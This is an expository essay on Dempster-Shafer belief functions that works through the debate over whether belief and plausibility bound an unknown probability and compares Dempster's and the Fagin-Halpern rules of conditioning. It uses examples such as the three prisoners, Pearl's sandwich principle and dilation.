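
Pl(A) = the highest value of P(A) over all P in the credal set.

The credal set consists of the probability functions we get by dividing each mass among the members of its focal set, in any proportions. The short-sighted witness's testimony puts 0.8 on {Peter, John} and 0.2 on the whole frame. The lowest probability that a man did it is 0.8, because the 0.2 can all go to Mary but the 0.8 must stay with the men. In general, mass must stay in A only if its focal set lies wholly inside A, so the minimum is Bel(A). Mass can go to A whenever its focal set overlaps A, so the maximum is Pl(A). Different hypotheses can reach their extremes in different functions. For example, Peter and John each have a maximum probability of 1, but no function gives 1 to both.

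Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, notes that some authors regard the whole theory as a special case of robust statistics because of this theorem. In robust statistics, a statistician works with a set of distributions instead of trusting one. Nobody disputes the theorem, but people disagree about whether any member of the credal set is the true probability of anything.

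### Twenty-five missing results

Sometimes one of them is. Suppose a clinic tested 100 patients and has lost some of the results. The file shows 40 positives and 35 negatives, and 25 results are missing. If we pick a patient at random and ask whether the test was positive, the masses are

m({positive}) = 0.40, m({negative}) = 0.35, m({positive, negative}) = 0.25,

so "positive" has a Bel of 0.40 and a Pl of 0.65. At least 40 of the patients tested positive, and at most 65 did. The true frequency exists, the clinic could find it by recovering the lost results, and it must lie between Bel and Pl.

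Halpern has a similar example with 100 marbles in a bag. Thirty are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a red marble is exactly 0.3, while for blue it could be anything from 0 to 0.7. He treats the difference between the upper and lower values as a measure of ignorance, so there is uncertainty about red but no ignorance. In cases like these, the gap is a range of possible values for an unknown probability, whereas with Betty's testimony about the tree it was the chance that her words prove nothing.

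Replacing the interval with a single number requires an assumption about the missing results. Ignoring them and reporting 40 out of 75, or 53 per cent, assumes that they resemble the others, which would be wrong if, say, staff had taken the positive ones out for follow-up and never returned them. Another option is to treat each missing result as the toss of a fair coin. Halpern repeats an objection to this from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. If we know nothing about a coin's bias but assign heads a probability of 1/2 on each toss, and treat the tosses as independent, we become more than 99.9 per cent sure that a million tosses will give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads, although we have no grounds for being so sure. In the clinic, the same assumptions make it about 96 per cent probable that between 48 and 57 of the patients tested positive, but nothing in the file supports that confidence.

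The bounds apply only to these 100 patients. A claim about the clinic's future patients would be an inference from a sample, and Shafer points out that samples ordinarily lead to estimates, confidence intervals, tests and posterior distributions, not to sets of distributions. The computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade had argued that data with set-valued entries, like the blanks in the file, do lead to such sets. Shafer replied that a statistician would ask how the blanks came about, and that modeling this process, even with unknown rules, would make the problem an ordinary statistical one. The bounds for the 100 patients are correct whatever the reason for the blanks, because they come from counting.

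Smets describes another situation in which an unknown probability exists and can be bounded. One person has a probability for some event and tells a second person only that it lies in a certain interval. The second person then knows the limits of that probability, although it measures the first person's opinion.

### Inner and outer measures

In *Two Views of Belief* (1990), Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin describe two views of belief functions. One uses a standard idea from measure theory and treats Bel as the inner measure that a probability function induces.

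Inner measures are for events that have not been assigned a probability. In the clinic there are four possibilities for a randomly chosen patient: a positive result on file, a negative result on file, a lost positive and a lost negative. The file gives the first a probability of 0.40, the second 0.35, and the last two together 0.25, without dividing the 0.25 between them. The event "positive" consists of the first and third possibilities. It has no assigned probability because it includes only one of the two lost results. Its inner measure is the probability of the largest event that has a probability and fits inside it, which is 0.40. Its outer measure is the probability of the smallest such event that contains it, which is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

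On a finite frame every inner measure is a belief function, and the undivided blocks are its focal sets. Focal sets often overlap, as {Peter, John} and the whole frame do, but blocks cannot. We can still represent such a belief function as an inner measure if we pair each interpretation of the evidence with each answer it allows. For the murder there are five pairs: sober with Peter or John, and drunk with Peter, John or Mary. The two sober pairs form a block with probability 0.8, and the three drunk pairs form a block with probability 0.2. "A man did it" contains the whole sober block and two of the three drunk pairs, so its inner measure is 0.8 and its outer measure is 1.

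This works for any belief function, including Betty's, so we can't use it to decide when the bounds reading is correct. An inner measure is defined whether or not the event has an unknown probability, but calling it a lower bound assumes that the event has one. The lost test results justify that assumption for the clinic, but Shafer denies that anything justifies it for Betty.

### Shafer's objection

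Shafer says he introduced the name "belief function" in 1976 to prevent people from interpreting the values as bounds on an unknown probability. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already used the phrase for a Bayesian's probability function. In 1992 Shafer was disappointed that people were still debating the question, and "disconcerted" that Pearl had written that belief functions were first interpreted as lower and upper probabilities. Pearl's claim had some historical support, because Dempster himself had used those terms.

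Shafer argues against reading Bel and Pl as bounds on an unknown probability. Betty's testimony gives "a tree fell" a Bel of 0.9 and a Pl of 1, so the credal set contains every probability from 0.9 to 1. If one of these is the true probability, it has to be either a frequency or someone's degree of belief. In a game of chance it would be both, because the known frequencies of a die are also the right degrees of belief about its next throw. But Shafer thinks the two are no longer the same when we know only bounds, since a frequency we don't know can't be our degree of belief.

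Suppose the unknown probability is a frequency. The 0.9 comes from earlier witnesses who were talking about other things, so it gives no frequency of trees falling on Shafer's car. We could imagine a long series of Bettys who all report a fallen tree and are right more than 90 per cent of the time, but Shafer objects that "this new story has nothing to do with that evidence". More generally, a bound on a frequency needs a correct reference class, the collection of cases in which we should count. Pearl might be able to guess the burglary rate for Los Angeles, but Shafer asks what he could learn from it about his own house on one sunny afternoon. Several reference classes may be partly relevant, and then there is no single frequency to bound.

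Suppose instead that the unknown probability is a degree of belief. The philosopher Isaac Levi interprets a set of probability functions as a state of indecision among different commitments to bet. Shafer replies first that, without frequencies, he sees no reason why degrees of belief should add up as probabilities do. This won't persuade a Bayesian, who has other arguments for additivity. His second reply, which seems to me the better one, is that the set is superfluous. He got from Betty's reliability to 0.9 without it, and deriving it afterwards adds nothing to his assessment of her testimony. He concludes that for a one-off testimony the set is a mathematical construct "with no conceptual significance".

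Smets agrees, and complains that "a serious confusion" on this point has spoiled much of the literature since the early 1980s. In the lower-probability approach, a person's belief is an unknown probability function in a credal set, and Bel is calculated from that set. In Smets's model, the belief function is the person's belief, and the credal set is a by-product. He does find a use for the set in betting. When the person has to bet, Smets divides each mass equally among the members of its focal set, so the betting probabilities depend on how finely we divide the answers. If we split "John" into "John alone" and "John with an accomplice", John gets two thirds of the 0.8 instead of half. According to a result that Smets credits to Nic Wilson, the betting probabilities from all possible divisions together make up exactly the credal set. So each member of the set is a probability that someone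 might use for betting, and none is the true probability that Bel approximates.

The statistician Peter Walley also doesn't need a hidden true probability, although he keeps the mathematics of bounds. Walley (1996) treats belief functions as special cases of "lower previsions". He interprets the lower number as a price at which someone would buy a bet and the upper number as a price at which they would sell it. The two prices can differ without there being a correct price between them.

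### Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat's defence

In *Understanding Evidential Reasoning*, Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat (1992) defend the view that belief and plausibility are lower and upper bounds on an unknown probability. They argue that the theory fits within classical probability, uses intervals of possible values to represent what we don't know, and needs no subjective or non-probabilistic explanation.

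In the joint probability distribution of Ruspini's model, Bel(A) and Pl(A) are bounds on the probability of A because whatever the evidence proves is true. The probability that A is true is therefore at least the probability that the evidence proves A, which is Bel(A). Likewise, the probability of not-A is at least Bel(not-A), so the probability of A is at most 1 − Bel(not-A), which is Pl(A).

The argument is valid, but its Bel need not equal Shafer's 0.9. Ruspini's Bel uses the probability that Betty is reliable *given what she said*, while Shafer's uses how often witnesses like her are reliable in general. Suppose witnesses like Betty reported on the car 1,100 times, and a tree had fallen in 100 of those cases. Nine in ten witnesses were reliable, both when a tree had fallen and when one hadn't, and the unreliable ones always reported a fallen tree.

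| | Reliable witness | Unreliable witness |
|---|---|---|
| Tree fell (100 occasions) | 90 report a fallen tree | 10 report a fallen tree |
| No tree fell (1,000 occasions) | 900 report no fallen tree | 100 report a fallen tree |

Suppose there are 200 reports of a fallen tree, of which 100 are true and 90 came from reliable witnesses. Ruspini's Bel is then 90/200 = 0.45, which is below the probability that a tree fell, 100/200 = 0.5. Shafer's Bel of 0.9 is above it. So if there is a probability that a tree fell, 0.9 may not be a lower bound on it.

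Shafer refuses to call Bel(A) a lower bound on P(A) because he has no evidence for some of the probabilities involved, such as those for trees falling on his car. "There is no P(A)," he writes. He asks how he could ignore those probabilities when judging whether Betty is reliable, once a model includes them. He adds that if we had evidence for every probability in the model, Pearl's objection would become very strong, because we could calculate how likely it is that a tree fell and would have little reason to care about the probability of a proof.

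Ruspini and colleagues seem to be right in an intermediate case. Their imaginary statistician checks only the reliability of witnesses who tell Betty's story. In the table, 90 of these 200 witnesses are reliable, so the statistician would have a genuine lower bound of 0.45 without knowing how often trees fall. An organisation that audited past reports of one kind could be in this position, but Shafer is not, because his experience is of witnesses on all sorts of subjects.

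Klopotek (2017), in *Dempster-Shafer Belief Function*, interprets Bel and Pl as exact frequencies of test results rather than as bounds, with Pl(A) as the probability of A. If 242 of 723 bottles of shampoo pass a test for high quality, and 52 of those also pass a test for some worse grade, then "high quality" has a Pl of 242/723 and a Bel of 190/723.

### Bounds that no belief function can match

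Every belief function gives the lower bounds of a set of probability distributions, but many sets of distributions have lower bounds that are not a belief function. For example, if each of the three suspects has a probability of at most 1/2, the lower bound is 0 for each suspect and 1/2 for each pair. A belief function with these values would need a mass of 1/2 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 3/2, but masses must sum to 1.

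Pearl, who uses the same example, admits that such knowledge is unusual because people can seldom specify an interval so precisely. He thinks his other examples are much more common. Suppose we know that half the patients in a ward have a fever and half have a cough, but not how many have both. Each of the four combinations (both, fever only, cough only, neither) could have a frequency of 0. "Fever", "no fever", "cough" and "no cough" each cover two combinations and have a frequency of exactly 1/2. Each of these four would therefore need a mass of 1/2, for a total of 2, but masses must sum to 1.

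Conditional information causes the same trouble. Say that it rains on 40 per cent of days with a west wind and on 70 per cent of other days, and that we don't know how often the wind is westerly. Depending on the wind, each combination of wind and rain could again have a probability of 0. The lowest possible probabilities for pairs of combinations include these:

| Hypothesis | Lowest probability |
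|---|---|
| Rain | 0.4 |
| No rain | 0.3 |
| West wind and rain, or neither | 0.3 |
| West wind or rain, but not both | 0.6 |

These four pairs would need masses adding up to 1.6. Pearl considers this state of knowledge very common, since we often know how likely one thing is given another without knowing how likely the other is.

The suspects' bounds break the superadditivity condition only when we take three hypotheses together. Halpern gives an example in which two are enough. Someone rolls one of two four-sided dice, and we don't know which. One die is fair, and the other lands only on 1 or 3, with equal chances. The lowest probabilities of "1 or 2" and "2 or 3" are both 1/2, and the lowest probability of "2" is 0. A belief function would therefore have to give "1, 2 or 3" at least 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1, but its probability with the fair die is 3/4.

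Some information disappears even when the bounds do form a belief function. In another of Halpern's examples, a bag holds 100 red, blue and yellow marbles. In one version, we know only that at most 50 are blue and at most 50 are yellow. In the other, we know only that there are as many blue as yellow. Both versions give the same lower and upper probabilities for every hypothesis, and so the same belief function, with mass 1/2 on {red, blue} and 1/2 on {red, yellow}. But the credal set of that belief function includes a bag with 50 blue marbles and no yellow ones, which is possible only in the first version. The difference matters if we then learn that a drawn marble is not red, because the probability that it is blue must be 1/2 in the second version but not in the first.

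Sets of probabilities can therefore represent more than lower and upper bounds can, and such bounds can represent more than belief functions can. This is a good reason to use the more general tools if the aim is to record what one knows about an unknown probability. Shafer replies that greater generality makes calculation harder and isn't always needed, and that people know bounds on frequencies less often than Pearl suggests.

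Pearl meant his examples to trouble people who reject the bounds reading too, because they also have to represent statements like "it rains on 40 per cent of days with a west wind". He has a point. If we enter the two facts about the ward as separate belief functions and combine them by Dempster's rule, each of the four combinations of fever and cough gets a mass of 1/4, as if the symptoms were independent, though we were not told that they are. Shafer does not allow this, because both frequencies concern the patients' actual condition and he bars Dempster's rule when more than one item is of that kind. His restriction avoids the mistake but leaves him without a way to use both facts. On the support reading, this limits which problems the theory can handle, but it gives no reason to think that 0.9 is the wrong measure of Betty's evidence.

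### Two views, and how to tell them apart

Halpern and Fagin think that many of the problems people have found in the theory come from confusing two views of Bel, as a generalised probability, as in the clinic, and as a representation of evidence, which they understand as something that turns one probability function into another. If the probability that a tree fell was 1/11 beforehand, combining it with Betty's testimony by Dempster's rule gives 1/2, as in the table of 1,100 occasions. If it was 1/2 beforehand, the result is 10/11. In both cases her testimony multiplies the odds by ten, the ratio of the plausibility that the tree fell (1) to the plausibility that it didn't (0.1). Her 0.9 describes the strength of the testimony, and the resulting probability can be well below it.

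According to Halpern and Fagin, it makes sense to update a generalised probability when we learn something, but to combine two belief functions by Dempster's rule only if they represent evidence. For example, two auditors separately check the clinic's 100 patients. Each proves that at least 40 tested positive but can establish nothing about the other 60, so each has a Bel of 0.4 and a Pl of 1 for "positive". Dempster's rule would raise the Bel to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. But both auditors may have found the same 40 patients, and if no others are positive, the true proportion is 0.4 and 0.64 is wrong as a lower bound. If instead two independent witnesses, each reliable 40 per cent of the time, both say that one particular patient tested positive, the masses are the same but 0.64 is correct, because it is the chance that at least one witness is reliable.

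So we can't tell from the numbers alone which view applies. We have to look at the cases they came from and ask whether m(B) is the proportion in which the evidence narrowed the answer to *this same question* down to B. If it is, and the evidence never excluded the true answer, then the frequency of A among those cases must lie between Bel(A) and Pl(A), for the same reason as in the clinic. If the masses are proportions of something else, such as reliable witnesses on assorted subjects, they measure support and don't bound how often A is true.

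| Example | What the masses are proportions of | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's file | Patients whose own result is positive, negative or lost | Bounds |
| Betty | Witnesses on all sorts of subjects | Support |
| Audited reports of fallen trees | Witnesses who all told this story | Bounds |

Even where belief and plausibility pass this test as bounds, they bound a frequency in a collection of cases. To apply those bounds to one patient or one tree, we still have to judge that the collection is the right one to use.

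The test also helps with the in-between cases for which Pearl said Shafer had no criterion. Suppose a blood analyser works properly on nine samples in ten and gives meaningless readings on the rest. Today's sample reads positive, which puts a mass of 0.9 on {ill} and 0.1 on {ill, not ill}. The 0.9 measures support and is not a lower bound, even though the machine answers the same question about every patient. It is the proportion of all samples on which the machine works properly, and most of those samples may have read negative, which is evidence for "not ill". The 0.9 is therefore not the proportion of cases in which the evidence narrowed the question down to "ill". To get a lower bound on the proportion of patients with positive readings who are ill, the laboratory would have to find out how often the machine was working properly when it gave a positive reading.

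## How should the two numbers change when something is learned?

Suppose the investigators learn for certain that Peter is innocent. The short-sighted witness's testimony put a mass of 0.8 on {Peter, John} and 0.2 on the whole frame, so before this John had a Bel of 0 and a Pl of 1. The two main rules for revising these numbers, one suited to the support reading and the other to the bounds reading, give different results for John.

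### Two rules for conditioning

Conditioning means revising beliefs to take account of a fact. Call the fact B. Dempster's rule of conditioning cuts each focal set down to the part that overlaps B and moves the whole mass there. Here B is {John, Mary}, so the 0.8 moves from {Peter, John} to {John}, the 0.2 moves from the whole frame to {John, Mary}, and John's Bel rises to 0.8. If a focal set does not overlap B at all, we drop its mass and scale up the rest. The general formulas are

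Pl(A | B) = Pl(A and B) / Pl(B)

Bel(A | B) = [Bel(A or not-B) − Bel(not-B)] / [1 − Bel(not-B)],

where "A | B" means "A given B". Dempster's rule of combination gives the same result if the second item of evidence puts all its mass on B. Smets named his transferable belief model after this transfer of mass, although he leaves out the rescaling.

The 0.8 for John makes sense as support. If the witness was sober, the culprit is Peter or John, and Peter is innocent, so it was John. The chance that the witness was sober is still 0.8, provided that Peter's innocence is not evidence either way.

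The other rule starts from the credal set. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, a paper that first circulated in 1989, condition every probability function in the set by the ordinary formula, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), and take the lowest and highest results. They prove that these are

Bel(A | B) = Bel(A and B) / [Bel(A and B) + Pl(not-A and B)]

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A and B) / [Pl(A and B) + Bel(not-A and B)].

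The lowest value comes from giving "A and B" only the mass that must stay there and "not-A and B" all the mass that can go there. The highest value comes from doing the reverse. Fagin and Halpern also prove that the result is always a belief function. Ruspini pointed out to them that the formula was already in Dempster's 1967 paper, though they describe it as "lost in a welter of notation" there.

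Their rule requires Bel(B) to be above 0. Here B is "John or Mary", whose Bel is 0, so the rule gives no answer about John. This is because the members of the credal set disagree completely about him once Peter is ruled out. One member gives Peter 0.8 and Mary 0.2, so ruling out Peter makes Mary certain. Another gives John probability 1. John's probability could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, whereas under Dempster's rule the testimony supported him to degree 0.8.

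The two rules agree if every focal set lies entirely inside or entirely outside B. They also agree when the belief function is additive, and then both are ordinary conditional probability. Otherwise the interval from Dempster's rule lies inside the Fagin–Halpern interval and can be much narrower.

### The three prisoners

The statistician Persi Diaconis brought an old probability puzzle into the debate in a 1978 review of Shafer's book. In Shafer's telling, one of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will die and the other two will go free. If the authorities drew lots, each man has a 1/3 chance of dying. The guard knows the result but may not tell Art his own fate. Art persuades him to name another prisoner who will go free, and the guard truthfully says "Carl". Art now thinks his chance of dying has risen to 1/2, since only he and Bob are left. But he already knew that at least one of the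 others would go free, so the guard could always have named one.

To work this out properly, the frame has to include what the guard says. There are four possible outcomes:

| Who will die | What the guard says | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Art | "Bob" or "Carl" | 1/3 on the two outcomes together |
| Bob | "Carl" | 1/3 |
| Carl | "Bob" | 1/3 |

The first mass stays undivided because we don't know how the guard chooses when he has a choice. At this point, Bel and Pl for "Art will die" are both 1/3.

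Now the guard says "Carl". Under Dempster's rule, Art's 1/3 moves to the single outcome "Art will die and the guard says Carl". Bob's 1/3 stays where it is, and Carl's drops out. Rescaling the two that remain gives 1/2 each, so Bel and Pl for "Art will die" are both 1/2. If the guard had said "Bob", the result for Art would have been the same.

For the Fagin–Halpern rule we need four numbers. "Art will die and the guard says Carl" has a Bel of 0 and a Pl of 1/3, while "Bob will die and the guard says Carl" has a Bel and a Pl of 1/3. The formulas then give

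Bel(Art will die | "Carl") = 0 / (0 + 1/3) = 0

Pl(Art will die | "Carl") = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2.

The answer depends on the guard's habits. Let α be the probability that he says "Carl" when Art is the condemned man. Then the probability that Art will die is (α/3) / (α/3 + 1/3) = α/(1 + α), which runs from 0 to 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1. Imagine 3,000 repetitions in which each man is the condemned one 1,000 times, and look only at those in which the guard says "Carl":

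| Whom the guard names if Art is to die | Cases in which Art dies | Cases in which Bob dies | Proportion in which Art dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bob | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bob or Carl, by tossing a coin | 500 | 1,000 | 1/3 |
| Always Carl | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1/2 |

Dempster's rule gives the last row. Fagin and Halpern explain that the rule works as if, before we condition on B, the process that determines the outcome had produced one in B whenever possible. Here this means a guard who says "Carl" whenever that is true. But when the guard says "Bob", the same rule gives the answer for a guard who says "Bob" whenever that is true, and no guard can have both habits.

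The missing gap misleads anyone who reads Bel and Pl as bounds. A Bel and a Pl of 1/2 would mean that we know the probability exactly, as we do with a fair coin. But we have learned nothing about the guard's habits, and if he always names Bob when he can, Art is safe. Pearl writes that the gap can "mysteriously disappear" like this and leave a false impression of precise information. He concedes that the Fagin–Halpern bounds are usually too wide to be of much use, though they show where knowledge is missing.

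Smets accepted the rise to 1/2, and so did Dubois and Prade, who argued that Art began with three equal possibilities and now has two. Pearl replied that the two are no longer equal, because the guard could have named Bob and didn't. In his example, Art asks 1,000 guards, none of whom knows about the others, and they all say "Carl". The obvious explanation is that none of them could say "Bob", because Bob is the one who will die. Dempster's rule still gives 1/2. If we know nothing about the guards, the credal set does no better. Its bounds are still 0 and 1/2, because the guards might all prefer to say "Carl". Pearl's example is convincing because it also assumes that 1,000 separate guards would not all happen to have the same preference.

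### The spoiled sandwich

Pearl also has an objection that does not depend on the bounds reading. If your belief in A would be at least x on learning that B is true, and at least x on learning that B is false, it should be at least x now. In symbols,

Bel(A) ≥ the smaller of Bel(A | B) and Bel(A | not-B).

He calls this the sandwich principle. Dempster's rule violates it in the prisoners' case, where Art's 1/3 becomes 1/2 whichever name the guard gives.

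His other example involves an actual sandwich. Mary has made one for lunch, either ham or turkey, and challenges Peter to guess which. If he guesses correctly, she will pay Paul $1,000. Peter has no idea, so he tosses a fair coin and will guess ham on heads and turkey on tails. The coin gives these masses:

m({ham and heads, turkey and heads}) = 0.5

m({ham and tails, turkey and tails}) = 0.5.

Paul wins if the outcome is "ham and heads" or "turkey and tails". Each focal set contains one winning outcome and one losing outcome, so "Paul wins" has a Bel of 0 and a Pl of 1. If Mary tells him that it is ham, the masses move to "ham and heads", where he wins, and "ham and tails", where he loses, so his Bel of winning rises to 0.5. It also rises to 0.5 if she says turkey.

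Rescaling can't be the cause, because we did none here. Pearl attributes the effect to the meaning of Bel as the probability that a claim can be proved. Neither heads nor tails alone proves that Paul wins. Heads proves it if we add "ham" as a premise, and tails proves it if we add "turkey".

In Pearl's story, Paul replies to Mary that he has a 50 per cent chance whichever sandwich it is, so he has a 50 per cent chance overall. His reasoning relies on knowing that the sandwich and the coin are independent. No belief function can express that independence and also leave us ignorant about the sandwich. The obstacle is the same as with the fever and the cough, because "heads", "tails", "Paul wins" and "Paul loses" would each need a mass of 0.5, for a total of 2 rather than 1.

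A person who acts on Bel will also violate the statistician L. J. Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if you would choose the same action whatever an experiment showed, you should choose it without running the experiment. Suppose Art thinks an escape attempt is worth the risk only if his chance of dying is above 0.4. Before he asks the guard, he puts that chance at 1/3 and stays in his cell. After either answer he puts it at 1/2 and tries to escape, so by the principle he should have tried without asking.

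Someone could also make money from Paul. While his Bel of winning is 0, he will sell his claim to the $1,000 for a dollar. Mary buys it, tells him what is in the sandwich, and sells it back for $499, which he is willing to pay because his Bel is now 0.5. He then has the same chance of winning as before, but $498 less. Smets would avoid this particular loss because he bets using what he calls the "pignistic" probability, which is 0.5 for Paul throughout. In the prisoners' case, though, the pignistic probability that Art will die also rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the guard says.

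Smets defended the lower number with an example of his own, which Pearl repeats. Someone will choose one of three killers, in a way we don't know. Each killer picks a weapon at random, with a 0.2 chance of a gun and a 0.8 chance of a knife. If we knew which killer would be chosen, our Bel for "gun" would be 0.2. Because we don't, Bel is the chance that all three pick guns, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Smets argued that whoever chooses the killer might prefer knives and might look at the weapons first. Pearl asked what happens if we know that the killer is chosen before the weapons are. Then the choice can't favour killers with knives, so 0.2 must be right. But Pearl saw no way to enter this knowledge into Smets's model. So 0.008 is a reasonable lower bound only if the person choosing might see the weapons first.

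Both sides accept that the sure-thing principle applies only if the action does not influence what the experiment shows. Pearl says that if he knew whether his readers would accept his argument, he would go to sleep in either case, but since he doesn't know, he stays up to improve it. That is not irrational, because his work may change their minds. This restriction doesn't exclude Paul's case, because his decision to sell has no effect on the sandwich.

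### Shafer on protocols

Shafer thinks the prisoners' puzzle is a warning about conditioning in general. He argues that even in ordinary probability, conditioning is strictly justified only if we have a protocol, a set of rules that settles in advance what we could learn and under what conditions. A game of dice has a protocol because we see the throws in order. In the puzzle, Art doesn't have one unless he knows how the guard chooses his answers.

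If Art instead asks "Will Carl go free?" and the guard says yes, Art's chance of dying really is 1/2, because the guard would have had to say no if Carl were the condemned man. Art learns the same fact about Carl in both versions of the story, but in the original the guard selects his information so that it never rules out Art as the condemned man. Shafer calls this systematic bias. Without a protocol, he allows conditioning only if we can judge that nobody chose the information in a biased way.

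Shafer applies the same test to belief functions. Dempster's rule requires independence, which for Shafer includes the absence of bias in how two items of evidence interact. Here chance has already determined who will die, and the guard's choice of what to say depends on the outcome. So Dempster's rule does not apply, even on the larger frame that includes the guard's answer. Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat also rejected the rule in this case because of this dependence. Pearl objected that evidence must depend on the truth in some way to be useful.

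Shafer's objection about bias is more specific than that, and it does explain why 1/2 is wrong for Art. But he adds that the rule might be appropriate if the three values of 1/3 came from evidence other than a random choice of victim. Pearl then imagines a case with one item of incriminating evidence against each prisoner. The guard's selective answer would be just as misleading there, so the way the victim was chosen can't be what matters most.

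Shafer finds the sandwich principle unconvincing as a general rule of reasoning, because it assumes that conditioning on B and on not-B makes sense. He grants that when we know from a protocol that we will learn one or the other, and our belief will rise either way, "it seems odd that it should not be up already". In everyday life we seldom have such a protocol. This limits Pearl's objection, but the objection still applies to the bet on Mary's sandwich, because Mary can announce in advance that she will tell Paul what is in it.

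The 0 can still be defended to some extent on the support reading. It meant that nothing Paul knew implied he would win, and was not an estimate of his chances. Once he learns "ham", the coin toss bears on whether he wins, which it did not before. Pearl answers that Paul, if asked how strongly he believed he would win, would say 50 per cent, and that English has no everyday expression for the quantity that is 0.

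### Do credal sets obey the principle?

The computer scientist Nic Wilson, who took part in the same debate, pointed out that credal sets violate the sandwich principle too. They do violate Pearl's first version of it, in which a belief should lie between the two values it could change to. For example, under the Fagin–Halpern rule, Art's lower value is 1/3 before the guard speaks and 0 after either answer.

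But credal sets do obey the "at least x" version, as Fagin and Halpern prove. Suppose A has a lower value of at least x both given B and given not-B. Then every probability function in the set gives A at least x in both cases. Under each function, the probability of A is an average of those two values, so it is also at least x, and so is the lowest value across the set. Wilson's point therefore shows only that lower bounds can fall whatever we learn. Pearl's complaint about Dempster's rule is that Bel can rise whatever we learn, and only a rise makes a person wait for news that could not matter. Wilson's point does not answer that complaint.

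The Fagin–Halpern rule has a different fault, in that its result can depend on the order in which we learn things. Suppose Peter, John and the sisters Mary and Anne drew lots to decide who would commit the murder, with the sisters sharing one straw. If the sisters lost, they chose between themselves who would do it, and we don't know how. The masses are 1/3 on {Peter}, 1/3 on {John} and 1/3 on {Mary, Anne}.

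If we learn that a man did it, Peter's probability is exactly 1/2, and learning afterwards that it wasn't Anne changes nothing. Now reverse the order. Learning that it wasn't Anne gives Peter and John each a Bel of 1/3 and a Pl of 1/2, depending on how much of the sisters' share belongs to Mary. If we keep only these new values and then learn that a man did it, the formula gives Peter

Bel = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5 and Pl = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5.

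The gap appears because the two men were equally likely in every original probability function, but the new belief function also allows unequal probabilities, such as 1/3 for Peter, 1/2 for John and 1/6 for Mary. Dempster's rule gives Peter 1/2 in either order.

The remedy is to keep the original belief function and condition it once on everything we have learned. Shafer is not sure that the order should be irrelevant, since a protocol fixes the order in which information can arrive. That is a fair point about games of chance, but here both orders end with the same knowledge about the same lottery, and the interval from 2/5 to 3/5 is a worse answer than 1/2. Pearl adds that the Fagin–Halpern rule covers only facts we are certain of, not uncertain reports.

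### The broken circuit

Smets argues for moving mass as Dempster's rule does. Suppose exactly one circuit in a piece of equipment has failed. Factory A makes better circuits than factory B, so we suspect a B-circuit, say with mass 0.7 on B and 0.3 on A. Then we learn that A-circuits are green and that B-circuits are either white or pink. Colour has nothing to do with failure, so the masses become 0.3 on {green} and 0.7 on {white, pink}.

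Smets compares two things we might learn next:

- Factory B supplied no pink circuits for this equipment.
- A sensor that can only tell pink from other colours reports that the broken circuit is not pink.

In the first case, everyone agrees that the 0.7 now belongs to white and that the belief in an A-circuit is still 0.3. Smets thinks the second case should have the same result. In both cases, what we learn about the broken circuit is that it is white if it came from factory B. He sees no reason why the sensor's report should make us more confident that the circuit came from factory A.

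A Bayesian who had divided the 0.7 equally between white and pink would disagree. Removing pink leaves 0.3 for green and 0.35 for white, so the probability of an A-circuit rises to 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. Smets replies that this would be right if someone had picked a circuit at random, but here one particular circuit has broken and we are trying to find out which.

His argument is good against the 0.46, which depends on an equal division that nothing supports, but it is a weaker defence of leaving the 0.3 alone. A report of "pink" would have proved that the circuit came from factory B, so a report of "not pink" must favour factory A at least slightly, unless there was no chance of pink to begin with. If nine in ten B-circuits were pink, the probability of an A-circuit would rise to 0.3/0.37, or about 0.81. The Fagin–Halpern rule gives a range from 0.3 to 1 for an A-circuit and from 0 to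 0.7 for a B-circuit. Dempster's rule therefore gives A the lowest value in its range and B the highest, which is correct if factory B makes no pink circuits.

Smets also defends the rule more formally, assuming that new information can only move mass from a set to its subsets and must leave nothing plausible outside B. Of the many transfers that meet these conditions, Dempster's rule commits us to the least, because it moves each mass to the whole of its overlap with B. This justifies the rule for someone who already thinks of belief as mass that moves in this way. The Bayesian objects that the sensor's report should also change how much mass is on each factory.

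### Dilation

When the guard answers Art, the credal set's exact 1/3 widens to a range from 0 to 1/2, whichever name the guard gives. Philosophers call this dilation. Smith uses an example from the philosopher Roger White to argue that dilation is a serious problem for people who represent belief by sets of probabilities, and that belief functions avoid it.

You have no idea whether some proposition p is true, but a friend knows. The friend paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, then writes whichever of "p" and "not-p" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin and it lands with "p" showing. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

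Before the toss, every probability function in your credal set gives heads 1/2, while p can have any probability from 0 to 1. Take a function that gives p the probability x. Given that "p" is showing, the coin landed heads if p is true and tails if p is false, so the probability of heads is

0.5x / [0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)] = x.

Since x can be anything, the value for heads now ranges from 0 to 1. The range would be the same if "not-p" were showing. Smith finds this unacceptable, because you have learned nothing that casts doubt on the coin. The philosopher James Joyce defends the result by arguing that what you saw is relevant to heads, but Smith answers that Joyce only shows how the model produces the result.

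With belief functions, we assign 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, and nothing to p or not-p. Seeing "p" leaves two possibilities, "p and heads" and "not-p and tails". Dempster's rule gives each 0.5, so Bel and Pl for heads both stay at 0.5, which is the result Smith wants.

However, Bel(p) has risen from 0 to 0.5, and Pl(p) has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The same would have happened if "not-p" had shown. This is the same spoiled sandwich effect as in Peter's guess. Once you have seen "p", the propositions "the coin landed heads" and "p is true" are either both true or both false, so they must have the same values. They had different values before, so at least one of them has to change. Dempster's rule gives p the coin's value of 0.5, whereas updating the credal set gives heads p's earlier values of 0 and 1.

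Smith accepts that your confidence in p should change and argues that the toss is evidence about p. If your friend wrote the truth on one face of a hundred-sided die and the falsehood on the other 99, rolling the die and seeing "p" should make you 99 per cent confident that p is false. The coin is the same kind of evidence with two sides instead of a hundred, so what it shows has a 50 per cent chance of being true.

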